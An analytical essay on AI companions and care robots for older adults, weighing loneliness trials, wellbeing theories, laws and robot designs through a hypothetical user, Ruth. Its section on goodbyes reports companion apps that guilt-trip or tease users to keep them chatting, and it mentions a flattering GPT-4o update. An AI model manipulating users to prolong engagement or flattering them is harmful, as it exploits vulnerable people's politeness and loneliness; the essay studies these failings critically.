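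Evidence on voice assistants is thinner. *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness* (Bennett, 2026) describes a study that gave an Amazon Echo to 34 people over 50 who lived alone and asked them to use it for at least 30 minutes a day. Loneliness fell slightly over three months, and more among those whose device had video. One man used his to call a niece, and the larger drop with video may be due more to this kind of contact with other people than to the assistant.

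Few of these studies examine whether more use brings more benefit. One that comes close, described in *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness*, sorted users of Hyodol, a care robot, into three groups by how they engaged with it. Loneliness fell in some groups, but not by a statistically significant amount. The same review describes a two-month study of 60 older people, half of them in a control group, in which a care robot reduced loneliness and depression. A robot can therefore help its users even if its usage log doesn't show how much.

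The trials also leave out some of the people who most need a careful robot. Murayama and Takase turned away three applicants because they were not lonely enough, and would have turned away the contented Ruth for the same reason. They also excluded people with cognitive impairment, so the Ruth with dementia could not have taken part. An effect among lonely people is not evidence of the same effect in someone who likes being alone. Broadbent and colleagues acknowledge that ElliQ surprised or annoyed some users by speaking first. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites other studies in which older people found such robots talkative, intrusive or patronising.

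### What companion apps do when the user says goodbye

A user who says goodbye has plainly told the system that she wants to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six companion apps respond to goodbyes. The companies behind most of these apps earn money from subscriptions, advertising or in-app purchases, so longer conversations can bring in more revenue.

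The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% contained a farewell, and the rate passed 50% in some of the longest. They then ran 200 short conversations on each app. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply.

On five of the apps, 37.4% of replies contained at least one manipulative tactic. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation designed for wellness, produced no such replies.

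In a follow-up experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a purpose-built companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. They received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, and could leave at once or stay for up to ten minutes. The table shows how common each tactic was among the manipulative replies in the audit and what people did after receiving it in the experiment.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent |
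|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 |
| Suggests that leaving will hurt the companion | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 |
| Describes holding the user back | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 |
| Continues as if there had been no goodbye | 3.2% | not tested | not tested |

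The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics. All five tested tactics kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral farewell did. The most effective was a mild one, a promise of one more thing to say.

Statistical analysis linked the extra use to curiosity and anger, but found no significant role for enjoyment. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that had continued, whose messages would all count as success in an engagement log. In about three-quarters, the person repeated that they were leaving, and 43% contained polite replies. After the chatbot "grabbed" one participant by the arm, the participant offered to come back after eight in the evening.

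The risk of losing customers would discourage companies from using the cruder tactics, but not the most effective one, the hint of something to miss. In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people the same replies and asked how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a 100-point scale. The average was 46 after a neutral reply, 74 after the one about physical restraint and 43 after the hint, even though people recognised the hint as manipulative.

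The audit is stronger evidence of what the apps do than of why they do it. A language model trained on human conversation could answer a goodbye with "leaving already?" without anyone having asked for it. De Freitas and colleagues point to Flourish as a sign that design intent matters, but one contrasting app is weak evidence. Replies that discourage people from leaving are a concern even if nobody planned them, because a company that keeps whichever version people use longest can end up keeping those replies too.

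The participants in the goodbye experiment averaged 42 years old, so the numbers may not apply to someone of 84, though politeness probably does. If Ruth were depressed and lonely, a plea not to leave could keep her in the conversation for some time, and an extra 15 minutes would look like evidence that she valued the company.

### Time with ChatGPT and loneliness

Longer use could still benefit people in the end. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a relevant randomised trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 adults, with an average age of 40, to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to have conversations that were personal, impersonal or on any subject.

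The engaging voice increased use to 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. At the same level of use, people with either voice were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than those who typed. These advantages shrank or disappeared as daily use rose. An expressive manner is therefore not harmful in itself, and banning warmth would not address the problem.

Across all the groups, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels. These associations were weak, and people's loneliness at the start predicted their loneliness at the end much better than their daily use did.

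The study can't show that the extra minutes made people lonely, because Fang and colleagues randomised the voice and the topic but not the time. Someone having a bad month may have talked to the chatbot more. The pre-registered questions listed in the companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), concern the voice and the kind of conversation. The study also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but the researchers note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

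An earlier survey of companion-chatbot users, *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness. It did find an indirect link through problematic use, and heavier users had smaller social networks. Time spent is therefore a poor proxy for wellbeing, especially since more of it went with slightly worse outcomes in the later study.

### Written policies on wellbeing

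Some developers, including ElliQ's maker, have responded by writing down that wellbeing comes before use. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the company's code of ethics in full, including a principle on wellbeing that the company added in 2026. Under this principle, the AI should always act in the user's best interest, and its power to change her behaviour should serve her wellbeing and quality of life. Its unprompted suggestions should follow her wishes "when possible".

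The code combines different accounts of wellbeing without ranking them. Its introduction lets the user's wishes guide every interaction, which fits a preference-based account. Another principle commits the robot to strengthening relationships between people and creating opportunities for them, which treats human company as good for the user, much as an objective list would. The two principles are compatible when a lonely user wants to ring her sister, but they conflict for Ruth, who is contented and wants to be left alone, because the robot has a standing duty to suggest phone calls. The words "when possible" leave open which principle should take priority.

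One rule in the code does work directly against time as a goal, by limiting how often the robot approaches the user each day. The published text doesn't give the limit, so readers can't tell whether it would leave Ruth with a quiet afternoon. The robot also has other safeguards. It promotes a wellness goal proposed by a carer only after the user agrees, and according to AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health*, users can name the people they would like the robot to contact about their progress.

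Berlinger and colleagues read the code as implying that it is unsound to value time with an AI above time with other people. The company still leads its publicity with interactions per day. Two of the paper's authors work for the company. The paper interprets documents and does not test whether the robot follows them.

The large chatbot developers have similar texts. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, its family of language models, Claude should care about people's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. It should avoid encouraging reliance that is not in someone's genuine interest, and reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. This is close to an informed-preference account of wellbeing. But the document also treats honesty, human connection and personal growth as marks of real care, and isolation as corrosive, which adds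 something like an objective list. It also warns against paternalism, so Claude presumably should not lecture someone who is content with little human contact.

In an August 2025 statement on what it optimises ChatGPT for, OpenAI said it cared less about time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came for. This preference-based standard works well for someone who wants a recipe. It is harder to apply to someone who came for company, since they have no task to finish. OpenAI also said it looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. But this is still a measure of use, so a dependent user's frequent visits would also count as evidence that the product is useful.

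Texts like these affect a model only through training. Anthropic uses the constitution to generate example conversations and to rank possible replies, so that training favours the replies that fit it better. Other training signals can push the model the opposite way. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and traced the fault partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of individual replies.

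The farewell audit would be a simple way to check compliance, because it needs only a goodbye and a record of the reply. De Freitas and colleagues' result for Flourish suggests that a product can pass. They chose to test companion apps rather than general assistants such as ChatGPT, and did not include ElliQ.

### What the law requires

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, covers systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. ElliQ appears to fit that description. Operators must have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts and must remind users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. A device that talks in short bursts through the day would rarely reach the three-hour reminder.

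California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, also requires a suicide-prevention procedure. It goes further by requiring reminders to take a break at least every three hours, but only for users the operator knows are minors. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals that encourage people to keep using a companion, but legislators removed that restriction. Neither law requires a companion to remind Ruth, who is 84, to take a break, or limits how often it may start a conversation with her.

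Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It would probably cover a companion that talked a confused user out of her savings, but probably not one that kept her chatting for an extra ten minutes every evening, which adds up to about 60 hours a year.

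China's rules on human-like AI interaction took effect in July 2026. Under the draft that its internet regulator published for comment in December 2025, providers could not make replacing social contact or inducing dependence a design goal. They had to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use and provide an easy way out of emotional companionship services, which had to stop when the user asked. They also had to encourage older users to name an emergency contact, and could not offer them simulations of their relatives. The duty to stop on request would rule out most of the replies in the farewell audit. It would help Ruth less, because she struggles with conversations that she did not start.

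## Lists of duties and quality-of-life scales as objectives

Rules against keeping people talking don't specify what a companion should do instead. One alternative to counting minutes is to list things that matter and have the system serve all of them. Whoever writes the list chooses its items before the user starts using the system, so such systems resemble objective-list accounts of wellbeing. Many of the lists include autonomy or control, which should help someone who wants to be left alone.

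### A robot with seven duties

*Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz) presents an eldercare robot that consults a list of duties before it acts. It must honour commitments (such as giving a reminder on time), maintain its own readiness, minimise harm to the patient, maximise good to her, minimise non-interaction, respect her autonomy and prevent immobility. Philosophers call these prima facie duties, meaning that each must be followed unless a weightier duty overrides it.

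The robot can charge its battery, remind the patient to take her medication, engage with her, warn her, notify an overseer or look for a task. It has ten possible perceptions: low battery, fully charged, time for a reminder, reminded, refused medication, persistent immobility, engaged, no interaction, warned and ignored warning. From its current perceptions, the software fills in a matrix with a row for each action and a column for each duty. A positive number means that the action satisfies the duty, a negative number means that it violates it, and the size of the number gives the degree. Anderson and colleagues work through an example in which every action scores 0 on harm, non-interaction and immobility. The other four columns are as follows:

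| Action | Commitments | Readiness | Good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The robot chooses to remind. Charging, reminding and seeking a task all total −1, so simple addition would not have produced that choice. The robot compares actions in pairs by subtracting one row from another. On commitments, reminding scores 2 higher than either alternative, but it scores 2 lower than charging on readiness and 2 lower than seeking a task on good to the patient. A principle, which is a set of clauses, determines which of these trades are acceptable. Each clause sets a minimum difference on one or more duties, and an action is preferable to its rival if it meets all the minimums in at least one clause. For the robot to choose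 reminding here, reminding must satisfy at least one clause against each alternative.

### How ethicists' cases become a principle

Anderson and Anderson's program GenEth, described in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, learns the clauses from dilemmas on which ethicists agree, so programmers do not write them. In one dilemma, a patient refuses medication. Notifying an overseer scores 1 on minimising harm and −1 on respecting autonomy, and keeping quiet scores the reverse. Notifying is the right answer because preventing harm matters more in this case. GenEth subtracts the scores for keeping quiet from those for notifying and records the result, +2 on minimising harm and −2 on respecting autonomy, as an example that the principle must cover.

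GenEth then searches for clauses that fit every example and are otherwise as general as possible. For medication, it learned that the robot should notify the overseer if any of the following is true:

- notifying is better by at least 1 on harm;
- notifying is better by at least 3 on benefit;
- notifying is worse by no more than 1 on harm, 3 on benefit and 1 on autonomy.

The last clause is odd because, taken literally, it requires the robot to notify even when notifying is worse on all three counts, provided it isn't too much worse. The program keeps each clause as broad as the examples allow, and no example ruled this combination out. This is a risk of learning from a small set of cases, though it may never matter here, since a call to a nurse rarely harms anyone.

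The Andersons checked their principles, which covered four domains, by giving five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions. The ethicists' answers matched the program's in 123 of 140 cases, or 88%. That figure is inflated, because 60% of the questions came from cases used in training and one of the ethicists had worked on the project. The ethicists' agreement also does not establish that older people would agree with the program's answers.

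The approach depends on an appeal to consensus. In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) argue that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. This is plausible for a patient who will soon be in pain without her tablets, but much less so for a contented woman who sits by the radio all afternoon, because the main accounts of wellbeing conflict in her case. Anderson and Anderson also think it unwise to let such systems work in any domain where ethicists cannot reach a consensus. By that standard, the robot should not yet be making decisions about the second woman's afternoons.

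### Ruth and "persistent immobility"

Suppose it does anyway. Ruth has been in her chair for three hours and hasn't spoken to the robot, so it registers both persistent immobility and no interaction. The scores below are invented, but they follow the pattern of the commitments column above, where the action that meets the need gets 1 and the rest get −1. Engaging with Ruth therefore scores 1 on both non-interaction and immobility, and every other action scores −1 on both. No reminder is due, so the commitments column is zero. The other columns are unchanged.

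The robot now goes over to Ruth and starts talking. Engaging scores 2 higher than charging on both non-interaction and immobility, but 2 lower on readiness. Compared with seeking a task, it scores 2 higher on the same two duties, but 2 lower on good to the patient. The choice depends on the learned principle, but even simple addition now favours engaging, which totals 0 against −2 for each alternative.

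Autonomy is on the list of duties, but it cannot protect Ruth from unwanted company, however much weight the principle gives it, because engaging with a patient scores 0 for autonomy in the published matrix. Warning a patient scores −1 and notifying an overseer scores −2, so autonomy can protect her from those actions. A designer could change the score for engaging to −1 when she has already turned down a conversation. But the robot would need a way to detect that, and the only refusals among its ten perceptions concern medication and warnings.

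The perceptions are also the same for all four versions of Ruth, so the matrix and the chosen action are too. The visit might help the Ruth with the sore hip, if she mentions it, but the contented Ruth just misses part of her programme.

The robot also has no option to do nothing. Charging comes closest, since seeking a task means going up to people and asking whether they need anything. Anderson and Anderson describe an imagined care-home robot called ETHEL, which charges in a corner until its battery is full enough. Its duty to do good then outweighs its duty to maintain itself, and it goes to visit the residents. Such a robot would leave Ruth in peace mainly when its battery was low.

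ETHEL handles medication more sensibly. When a resident says during a conversation that he will take his tablets later, it accepts the delay because his autonomy outweighs a small benefit. By the second reminder, a doctor has indicated that he will soon be in a lot of pain without them. When he ignores this reminder, ETHEL explains the problem to him and then tells a nurse. The weight it gives a refusal therefore depends on the stakes, which is an advantage over a reward that treats every silence alike. The robot can also trace its choice through a clause to the original cases, so Ruth's daughter could ask why it had disturbed her mother and get an answer she could dispute.

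### A robot that maximises health

An earlier proposal, *The Utilibot Project* (Cloos, 2005), avoids conflicts between duties by giving a household robot a single aim, to maximise human wellbeing. Cloos understood wellbeing as the degree to which a person is fully functioning, but reduced it to health and safety for the first version. The user would fill in a medical questionnaire and wear a sensor for heart rhythm, blood pressure, temperature, breathing and blood oxygen. The robot would estimate the probable effects of each action on the user's health and choose the action with the highest expected value.

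Cloos wanted quantities that a robot could measure, because roboticists could not build machines that recognised "harm" in general. His design handles accidents sensibly. Before mopping the kitchen, the robot might ask whether the user plans to go in during the next twenty minutes, since she could slip on the wet floor. In an emergency, it would call an ambulance and send her readings ahead.

The first Utilibot would probably leave Ruth alone, because her vital signs are steady and a conversation would not improve them. It would do the same if she were depressed. If a later version looked further ahead and counted the effects of years of sitting on her heart and muscles, the same objective would give it a reason to get her out of the chair every afternoon, and it would give no weight to her enjoyment of the radio.

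### Needs and elements of flourishing

Other lists are for designers to use before they build anything. *Designing for flourishing* (Klier and Lugrin, 2025) combines two lists from psychology for robots that serve cognitively healthy older adults. The first comes from Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory, which holds that people have three basic psychological needs: autonomy, competence and relatedness. The second is PERMA, Martin Seligman's acronym for positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Engagement here means absorption in an activity, with or without a device.

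The needs mainly guide how a robot should behave. In a storytelling session, for example, it could let the listener choose what happens next (autonomy), give her small riddles (competence) and encourage her to share the story with her family (relatedness). The PERMA elements can suggest what the robot should offer. For accomplishment, Klier and Lugrin imagine daily challenges, such as exercise on Monday, writing a journal on Tuesday and calling the grandchildren on Wednesday. For meaning, the robot might say that it needs fresh air and ask the user to open a window, so that she feels she is caring for it. A user who knows that the robot doesn't need air may not find the task very meaningful.

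The theory suits Ruth better than these examples do. Klier and Lugrin define autonomy as experiencing one's actions as self-endorsed and in line with one's own interests and values. An afternoon of radio that Ruth has chosen for herself fits this definition. But they say a robot can best support autonomy by offering choices, and every offer interrupts the programme.

The proposed measurements add to the difficulty. Before an interaction, the user fills in the PERMA-Profiler, a questionnaire with three items for each element. Afterwards, she answers adapted items, such as how often she felt joyful during the game with the robot. Designers can then compare the two sets of answers and improve whichever element scored low. This is much better than counting replies, but the adapted questions apply only to time spent with the robot. If Ruth spends a joyful afternoon without it, designers learn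 nothing about that afternoon.

### Autonomy first

Most lists leave open what to do when two items conflict. Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, take a position on this. They wrote their framework for ACCOMPANY, a European project that adapted the Care-O-bot, a wheeled robot that can fetch things, give reminders and call for help. The framework has six values, whose underlying principles Draper, Hervé and colleagues explored with focus groups of older people:

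| Value | What it means |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Deciding on one's own goals in life and how to pursue them |
| Independence | Carrying out those goals without needing anyone else's permission, help or resources |
| Enablement | Having what one needs to act on one's choices |
| Safety | Being able to keep out of harm's way without difficulty |
| Privacy | Getting on with one's life without being watched |
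| Social connectedness | Seeing friends and loved ones regularly, and meeting strangers safely if one wants to |

Sorell and Draper argue that autonomy normally takes priority, even over safety, because an older person is just as much an adult as a younger one. Nobody thinks a forgetful or clumsy 45-year-old has lost the right to run their own life, so forgetfulness or slow walking cannot take that right away at 84. If a user would rather be bruised for a week than use a walking frame, the robot should let her get up without it, and she should be able to switch off its prompts. Serious threats to life are an exception. A robot should not drop a user from a balcony at her request, partly because it normally couldn't tell whether the request was competent and autonomous.

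Social connectedness, too, is valuable only if the user chooses it. Sorell and Draper point out that contact can empower busybodies without benefiting the user, and that someone who dislikes all the available company might understandably prefer isolation. So if Ruth is content and turns down a phone call, a robot following this framework should drop the suggestion.

Ruth's refusal to go for a walk is more complicated, because Sorell and Draper treat a dislike of company as a matter of taste but regard working against a robot meant to keep someone mobile as a kind of resistance to independence. They suggest that the robot might refuse to do things she could reasonably do for herself, and that whether this is acceptable may depend on what she agreed to when the robot arrived. So Ruth could decline her sister's call without consequences, but if she refuses to walk, the robot might not fetch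 tea that she could get herself.

This seems inconsistent with putting autonomy first. If Ruth knows that she may become less mobile and prefers the chair anyway, she has set a goal and chosen her means, which is how the framework defines autonomy. An earlier agreement would strengthen the case for what the robot does, as it does when a patient has asked a physiotherapist to push her. But it is unclear why Ruth isn't allowed to withdraw that agreement, given that she can switch off prompts about her safety.

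Sorell and Draper limit their framework to people with nearly full cognitive function, so it gives little guidance for the case in which Ruth has dementia. They also consider the objection that the framework ignores carers, who may have to give up some of their own choices when an older person takes risks. They reply that the burden of proof should generally lie with the carers.

### Capabilities

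Nussbaum's list of capabilities covers what people are able to do rather than what they do. Amartya Sen explained the difference by comparing someone who is fasting with someone who is starving. Both go without food, so they have the same nutritional functioning,
where "functioning" means what a person actually does or is. But only the person who is fasting could eat, and therefore has the capability to be well nourished.

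Sharkey's *Robots and Human Dignity* assesses care robots using Nussbaum's version of the capability approach, which lists ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. A life worthy of human dignity requires a threshold level of each, so a surplus of one cannot make up for a lack of another. The matrix of duties and the weighted rewards do allow such trade-offs.

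Sharkey finds that the same robot can widen some capabilities and narrow others. A powered suit that helps a frail person walk improves her bodily integrity, which includes moving freely from place to place, and can thereby improve her affiliation by letting her visit people again. A monitoring robot may protect her health and put her in touch with her family, but her family may then visit less. If the robot stops her from leaving the building, it limits her freedom, which is a loss under the capability approach even when the motive is safety.

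Sharkey opens with an imagined scene: a robot brings an old woman a tray of food, tries to talk about the weather and encourages her to eat everything. She sighs and eats it all. A log would show a finished meal, which would count as a success. Someone assessing her capabilities would also want to know whether she could have left half of it, or had another person to eat with.

The contented Ruth and the Ruth with the sore hip differ in the same way as Sen's two people. The contented Ruth could go out but doesn't, while the other wants to go out and can't. A step counter gives the same reading for both, because sensors record functionings. If the robot sees Ruth walk to the gate on Tuesday, it has good evidence that she was able to that day. If she stays in on Wednesday, it has no evidence of whether she could have gone if she had tried, and the simplest way to get some idea is to ask her.

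A robot that optimised for a user's capabilities would act quite differently from one that optimised for her activity. It might keep her walking frame within reach, tell her that the lift is working again and then say nothing more, since an opportunity counts whether or not she takes it. But training such a robot requires a reward signal, and the most readily available one is the number of walks she takes. A robot trained on that signal would learn to get her to walk more, though its makers might still describe its purpose as expanding her capabilities.

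Sorell and Draper doubt that the approach suits old age at all. Nussbaum's version draws on Aristotle's idea of flourishing for a species, and they think this favours certain stages of life without justification. Almost everyone of 84 will score poorly against a list that describes a vigorous adult of 40. Nussbaum keeps the same list for disabled people because shorter lists make it too easy to give up on them, as when people assumed that someone blind or deaf could not go to university. Sharkey defends the approach but accepts that it needs adapting to later life.

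### Scoring Ruth on a capability scale

Health economists have made such an adaptation in ICECAP-O, a short questionnaire for older people with five domains drawn from interviews with older people in Britain. The domains are attachment (love and friendship), security (thinking about the future without concern), role (doing things that make one feel valued), enjoyment, and control (described in the questionnaire as independence). Each has four possible answers. For attachment, they range from being able to have all the love and friendship one wants to not being able to have any.

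Every answer has a value, and the total runs from 0 for no capability to 1 for full capability. Joanna Coast and colleagues, who published the British values in 2008, derived them from the choices of people aged 65 and over. They showed each person a series of imagined lives, with one answer from each domain, and asked which feature of each life was the best and which the worst. The pattern of choices across many people gives these values:

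| Domain | Best answer | Second | Third | Worst answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | 0.254 | 0.233 | 0.134 | −0.013 |
| Security | 0.179 | 0.107 | 0.066 | 0.032 |
| Role | 0.192 | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.015 |
| Enjoyment | 0.166 | 0.164 | 0.119 | 0.017 |
| Control | 0.209 | 0.185 | 0.108 | −0.051 |

Suppose the contented Ruth gives the best answer for attachment and enjoyment, because she can have all the friendship and pleasure she wants. She has a few worries about the future, can do many but not all of the things that make her feel valued, and is independent in many things, so she gives the second-best answer in the other three domains. Her score is 0.254 + 0.107 + 0.179 + 0.166 + 0.185 = 0.891, which is high even though she spends her afternoons in a chair.

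A robot that tried to raise this score would have no reason to suggest a phone call or a quiz, since attachment and enjoyment are already at their maximum. Security accounts for 0.072 of the 0.109 missing from her score, so the robot could help most by easing her worries about the future, perhaps by helping her arrange who would come if she fell. If the Ruth with the sore hip gave the second answer for attachment and security and the third for the rest, she would score 0.697. Her largest possible gain would be in control, so the robot would have good reason to find out why she can no longer manage.

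The values are averages, however, and Ruth's own priorities may differ. She might give up much friendship to keep her independence, but the scale gives attachment slightly more weight than control.

ASCOT, the Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit from the University of Kent, covers more of what care services provide. It has eight domains: control over daily life, personal cleanliness and comfort, food and drink, personal safety, social participation, occupation, the cleanliness and comfort of the home, and dignity. Each again has four levels of answer, weighted by the preferences of the general public in England. A score of 1 is the best possible state and 0 is equivalent to being dead, with the worst combination slightly below 0. The top answers for social participation and occupation describe someone who has as much contact as she wants and spends her time as she likes, so the contented Ruth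 would score well here too. One version also includes questions about what life would be like without the service, to estimate how much the service contributes.

Either scale would be hard to use as a training target because people fill in questionnaires every few weeks or months, while a robot may act dozens of times a day, so a developer couldn't easily tell which action changed the total. The totals may not change much anyway. Klier and Lugrin cite a review of randomised trials, mostly among people with cognitive impairments, that found no significant effect of social robots on older people's quality of life. A developer would be tempted to predict the scores from daily sensor data, but that would again mean inferring what Ruth can do from what she does.

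### When a list scores a life its owner does not care about

The main objection to all these lists is that they can credit people with goods that mean nothing to them, as with the carpenter who finds intellectual work hollow. Heathwood adds that if an objective-list theory were true, one perfectly good way to reward a man would be to give him something on the list that he couldn't care less about, but people don't reward each other like that. He thinks the problem is specific to wellbeing, because wellbeing is value for someone. A person's virtue may be good impersonally even if he sees no reward in it, but it is much harder to believe that something has made his own life better when it has no connection to anything he cares about.

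Including control and enjoyment on the list, as ICECAP-O does, helps, but the other items can still outweigh them when a system adds up the scores. For example, a list might score company, enjoyment and control from 0 to 10. Left alone, Ruth scores 1, 8 and 9, a total of 18. If the robot keeps her talking, she scores 8, 5 and 6, a total of 19. The second afternoon gets the higher total even though Ruth has less enjoyment and less control, and never wanted the company. The Andersons' robot has a similar but more severe problem, because autonomy is one of its duties but engaging with someone doesn't count as reducing it.

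One remedy is to count company only if she wants or enjoys it, as a hybrid theory would. The quiet afternoon then scores higher, by 17 to 11. The wording of ICECAP-O has a similar effect. People report whether they can have the love and friendship *they want*, so someone who wants little of either can still get the top score.

That wording reintroduces a problem that capabilities were supposed to solve. Nussbaum distrusts satisfaction as a measure partly because of adaptive preferences, where people in restricted circumstances learn to accept or even prefer them. If Ruth had stopped wanting friends after years without visitors, she could truthfully say she had all the friendship she wanted, and she would score the full 0.254. A list that scored company regardless of what people want would count her isolation as a loss, but it would also send the robot to interrupt the woman who has plenty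 of friends and is enjoying the radio.

Even enjoyment may not belong on every user's list. Heathwood imagines a climber who cares little for pleasure and would give it up to reach the world's tallest peaks. How well her life goes seems to depend on reaching them, so a system that counted a pleasant afternoon at home as good for her would make the same mistake as one that counted organic chemistry as good for the carpenter. Control may not matter much to everyone either, since some people are glad to let a daughter run things. A designer who keeps revising the list to fit such cases will end up with a single item, getting what one cares about, and the system will then have to find out what that is for each user.

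## Learning what the user prefers

The simplest way to find out what someone cares about is to ask her. A system can also watch what she chooses, or try to work out what she wants while helping her. Each method gives an estimate of her preferences. On a preference-based account of wellbeing, the system could use a good enough estimate to determine what is good for her.

### Asking

Many nursing homes in the United States use the Preferences for Everyday Living Inventory (PELI), an interview in which residents rate how important everyday matters are to them. Researchers wrote it for people receiving care at home and then revised it into a 72-item version for nursing homes. Hicks, Abbott and colleagues (2020), in *Patterns of preference importance ratings among African-American and White nursing home residents*, analysed interviews with 317 residents. African-American residents rated 26 of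 the items as more important than White residents did, and the other 46 showed no significant difference. A robot that started from the average ratings of White residents would therefore underestimate how important more than a third of the items are to African-American residents.

Since 2016, Ohio has counted use of the Preferences for Everyday Living Inventory as one factor in the quality part of a nursing home's daily Medicaid payment. *We Read His PAL Card at the Funeral* (Abbott and Degenholtz, 2019) explains that homes can also put a resident's main likes on a card so that the whole care team knows them. *The Impact of Implementing the Preferences for Everyday Living Inventory* (Abbott, Bowblis and colleagues, 2022) found, in 1,300 yearly records from Ohio homes, that homes using the inventory fully were more likely to have a four- or five-star survey rating. This is mildly encouraging,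 but a star rating describes the home and does not show whether any one resident got what she asked for.

Residents often don't get what they say they prefer. Abbott and Williams (2020), in *From Micro to Macro*, describe interviews in which 27 care workers talked about a pervasive avoidance of risk, and they identify shift assignments and schedules as further barriers. Residents' stated preferences can also be hard to act on. *Aged care residents’ prioritization of care* points out that a resident may give every item the highest rating, so the items can't be ranked. If a resident rates both quiet afternoons and calls from her sister as very important, a robot can't tell from those ratings whether to put a call through during her afternoon programme.

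Comparing options in pairs would produce a ranking, but it is exhausting. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) measured this burden in a study of 10 adults with partial or complete paralysis, whose average age was 45. They watched videos of a robot preparing a meal and stated preferences about its speed, its distance from them and how often it notified them. Comparing every pair would have taken 153 questions, and participants answered about 41 in the 30 minutes allowed. An ordinary questionnaire took just over four minutes. Saying or typing what they thought took participants just over six minutes, but they found it less demanding, mentally and physically, than the questionnaire.

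A language model then turned these remarks into rules for the robot. It sorted them into categories that occupational therapists use, inferred a default setting, any exceptions and a reason for each, and rewrote the result as a tree of yes-or-no questions. Recording the reason could matter a good deal for Ruth. If she said "I don't like getting up, it catches me in the hip", the system could record the trouble with her hip as well as her reluctance to get up. Therapists judged the resulting rules safe and faithful to what the participants wanted, but the study had only ten participants, none selected for old age, so it doesn't show how well this would work for someone aged 84.

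Older people seem able to hold such a conversation. In *Helping the Helper* (2026), 34 older adults with a median age of 72 rated follow-up questions that a language model had written about problems with technology, and mostly felt able to answer them. But those questions were about a device that somebody wanted fixed, so the finding may not apply to Ruth, who hasn't reported a fault.

Some developers try to ask users fewer questions by learning from other people. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) used conversations with invented users to train an assistant that makes unprompted suggestions. It concludes that such training can find the ways people's preferences differ, such as on timing and how much the assistant does by itself, but can't determine what each person wants. For Ruth, the main question is timing. Other developers turn to carers. In *Longitudinal Robot Learning from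 Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026), relatives, nurses and therapists of older people taught a pair of robot arms household tasks over three visits. A robot trained this way learns how the carer wants a task done, but the person living with the robot may want it done differently.

### What nine refusals in ten reveal

A system can learn a user's preferences by watching them, which saves them from answering questions. *PARAssist* (2026) describes a robot that learned how someone liked to make a pizza, including the order of the steps, by watching them do their share of the work. It also learned from buttons the person pressed to show approval or disapproval.

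To get from choices to preferences, a system needs an assumption about how the two are related. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out the most common one, known as Boltzmann rationality:

chance of choosing an option ∝ exp(β × value of the option)

The probability that a person chooses an option rises with the exponential of its value to her. The number β measures how reliably she chooses the option she values most. When β is zero she chooses at random, and when it is large she chooses that option almost every time.

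Suppose a robot offers Ruth a walk every day and she declines nine times out of ten. Set β to 1, which fixes the scale. With only two options, the difference between their values is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their chances:

value of a walk − value of rest = ln(0.1 ÷ 0.9) ≈ −2.2

A walk is worth 2.2 less to her than staying in the chair, and a system with this model would conclude that she likes to rest. Suppose, though, that her hip hurts and the pain lowers the value of every walk by 3. The same record then implies that, without the pain, a walk would be worth 0.8 more to her than rest, because 0.8 − 3 = −2.2. The model predicts that she would accept about seven walks in ten if a doctor cured her hip.

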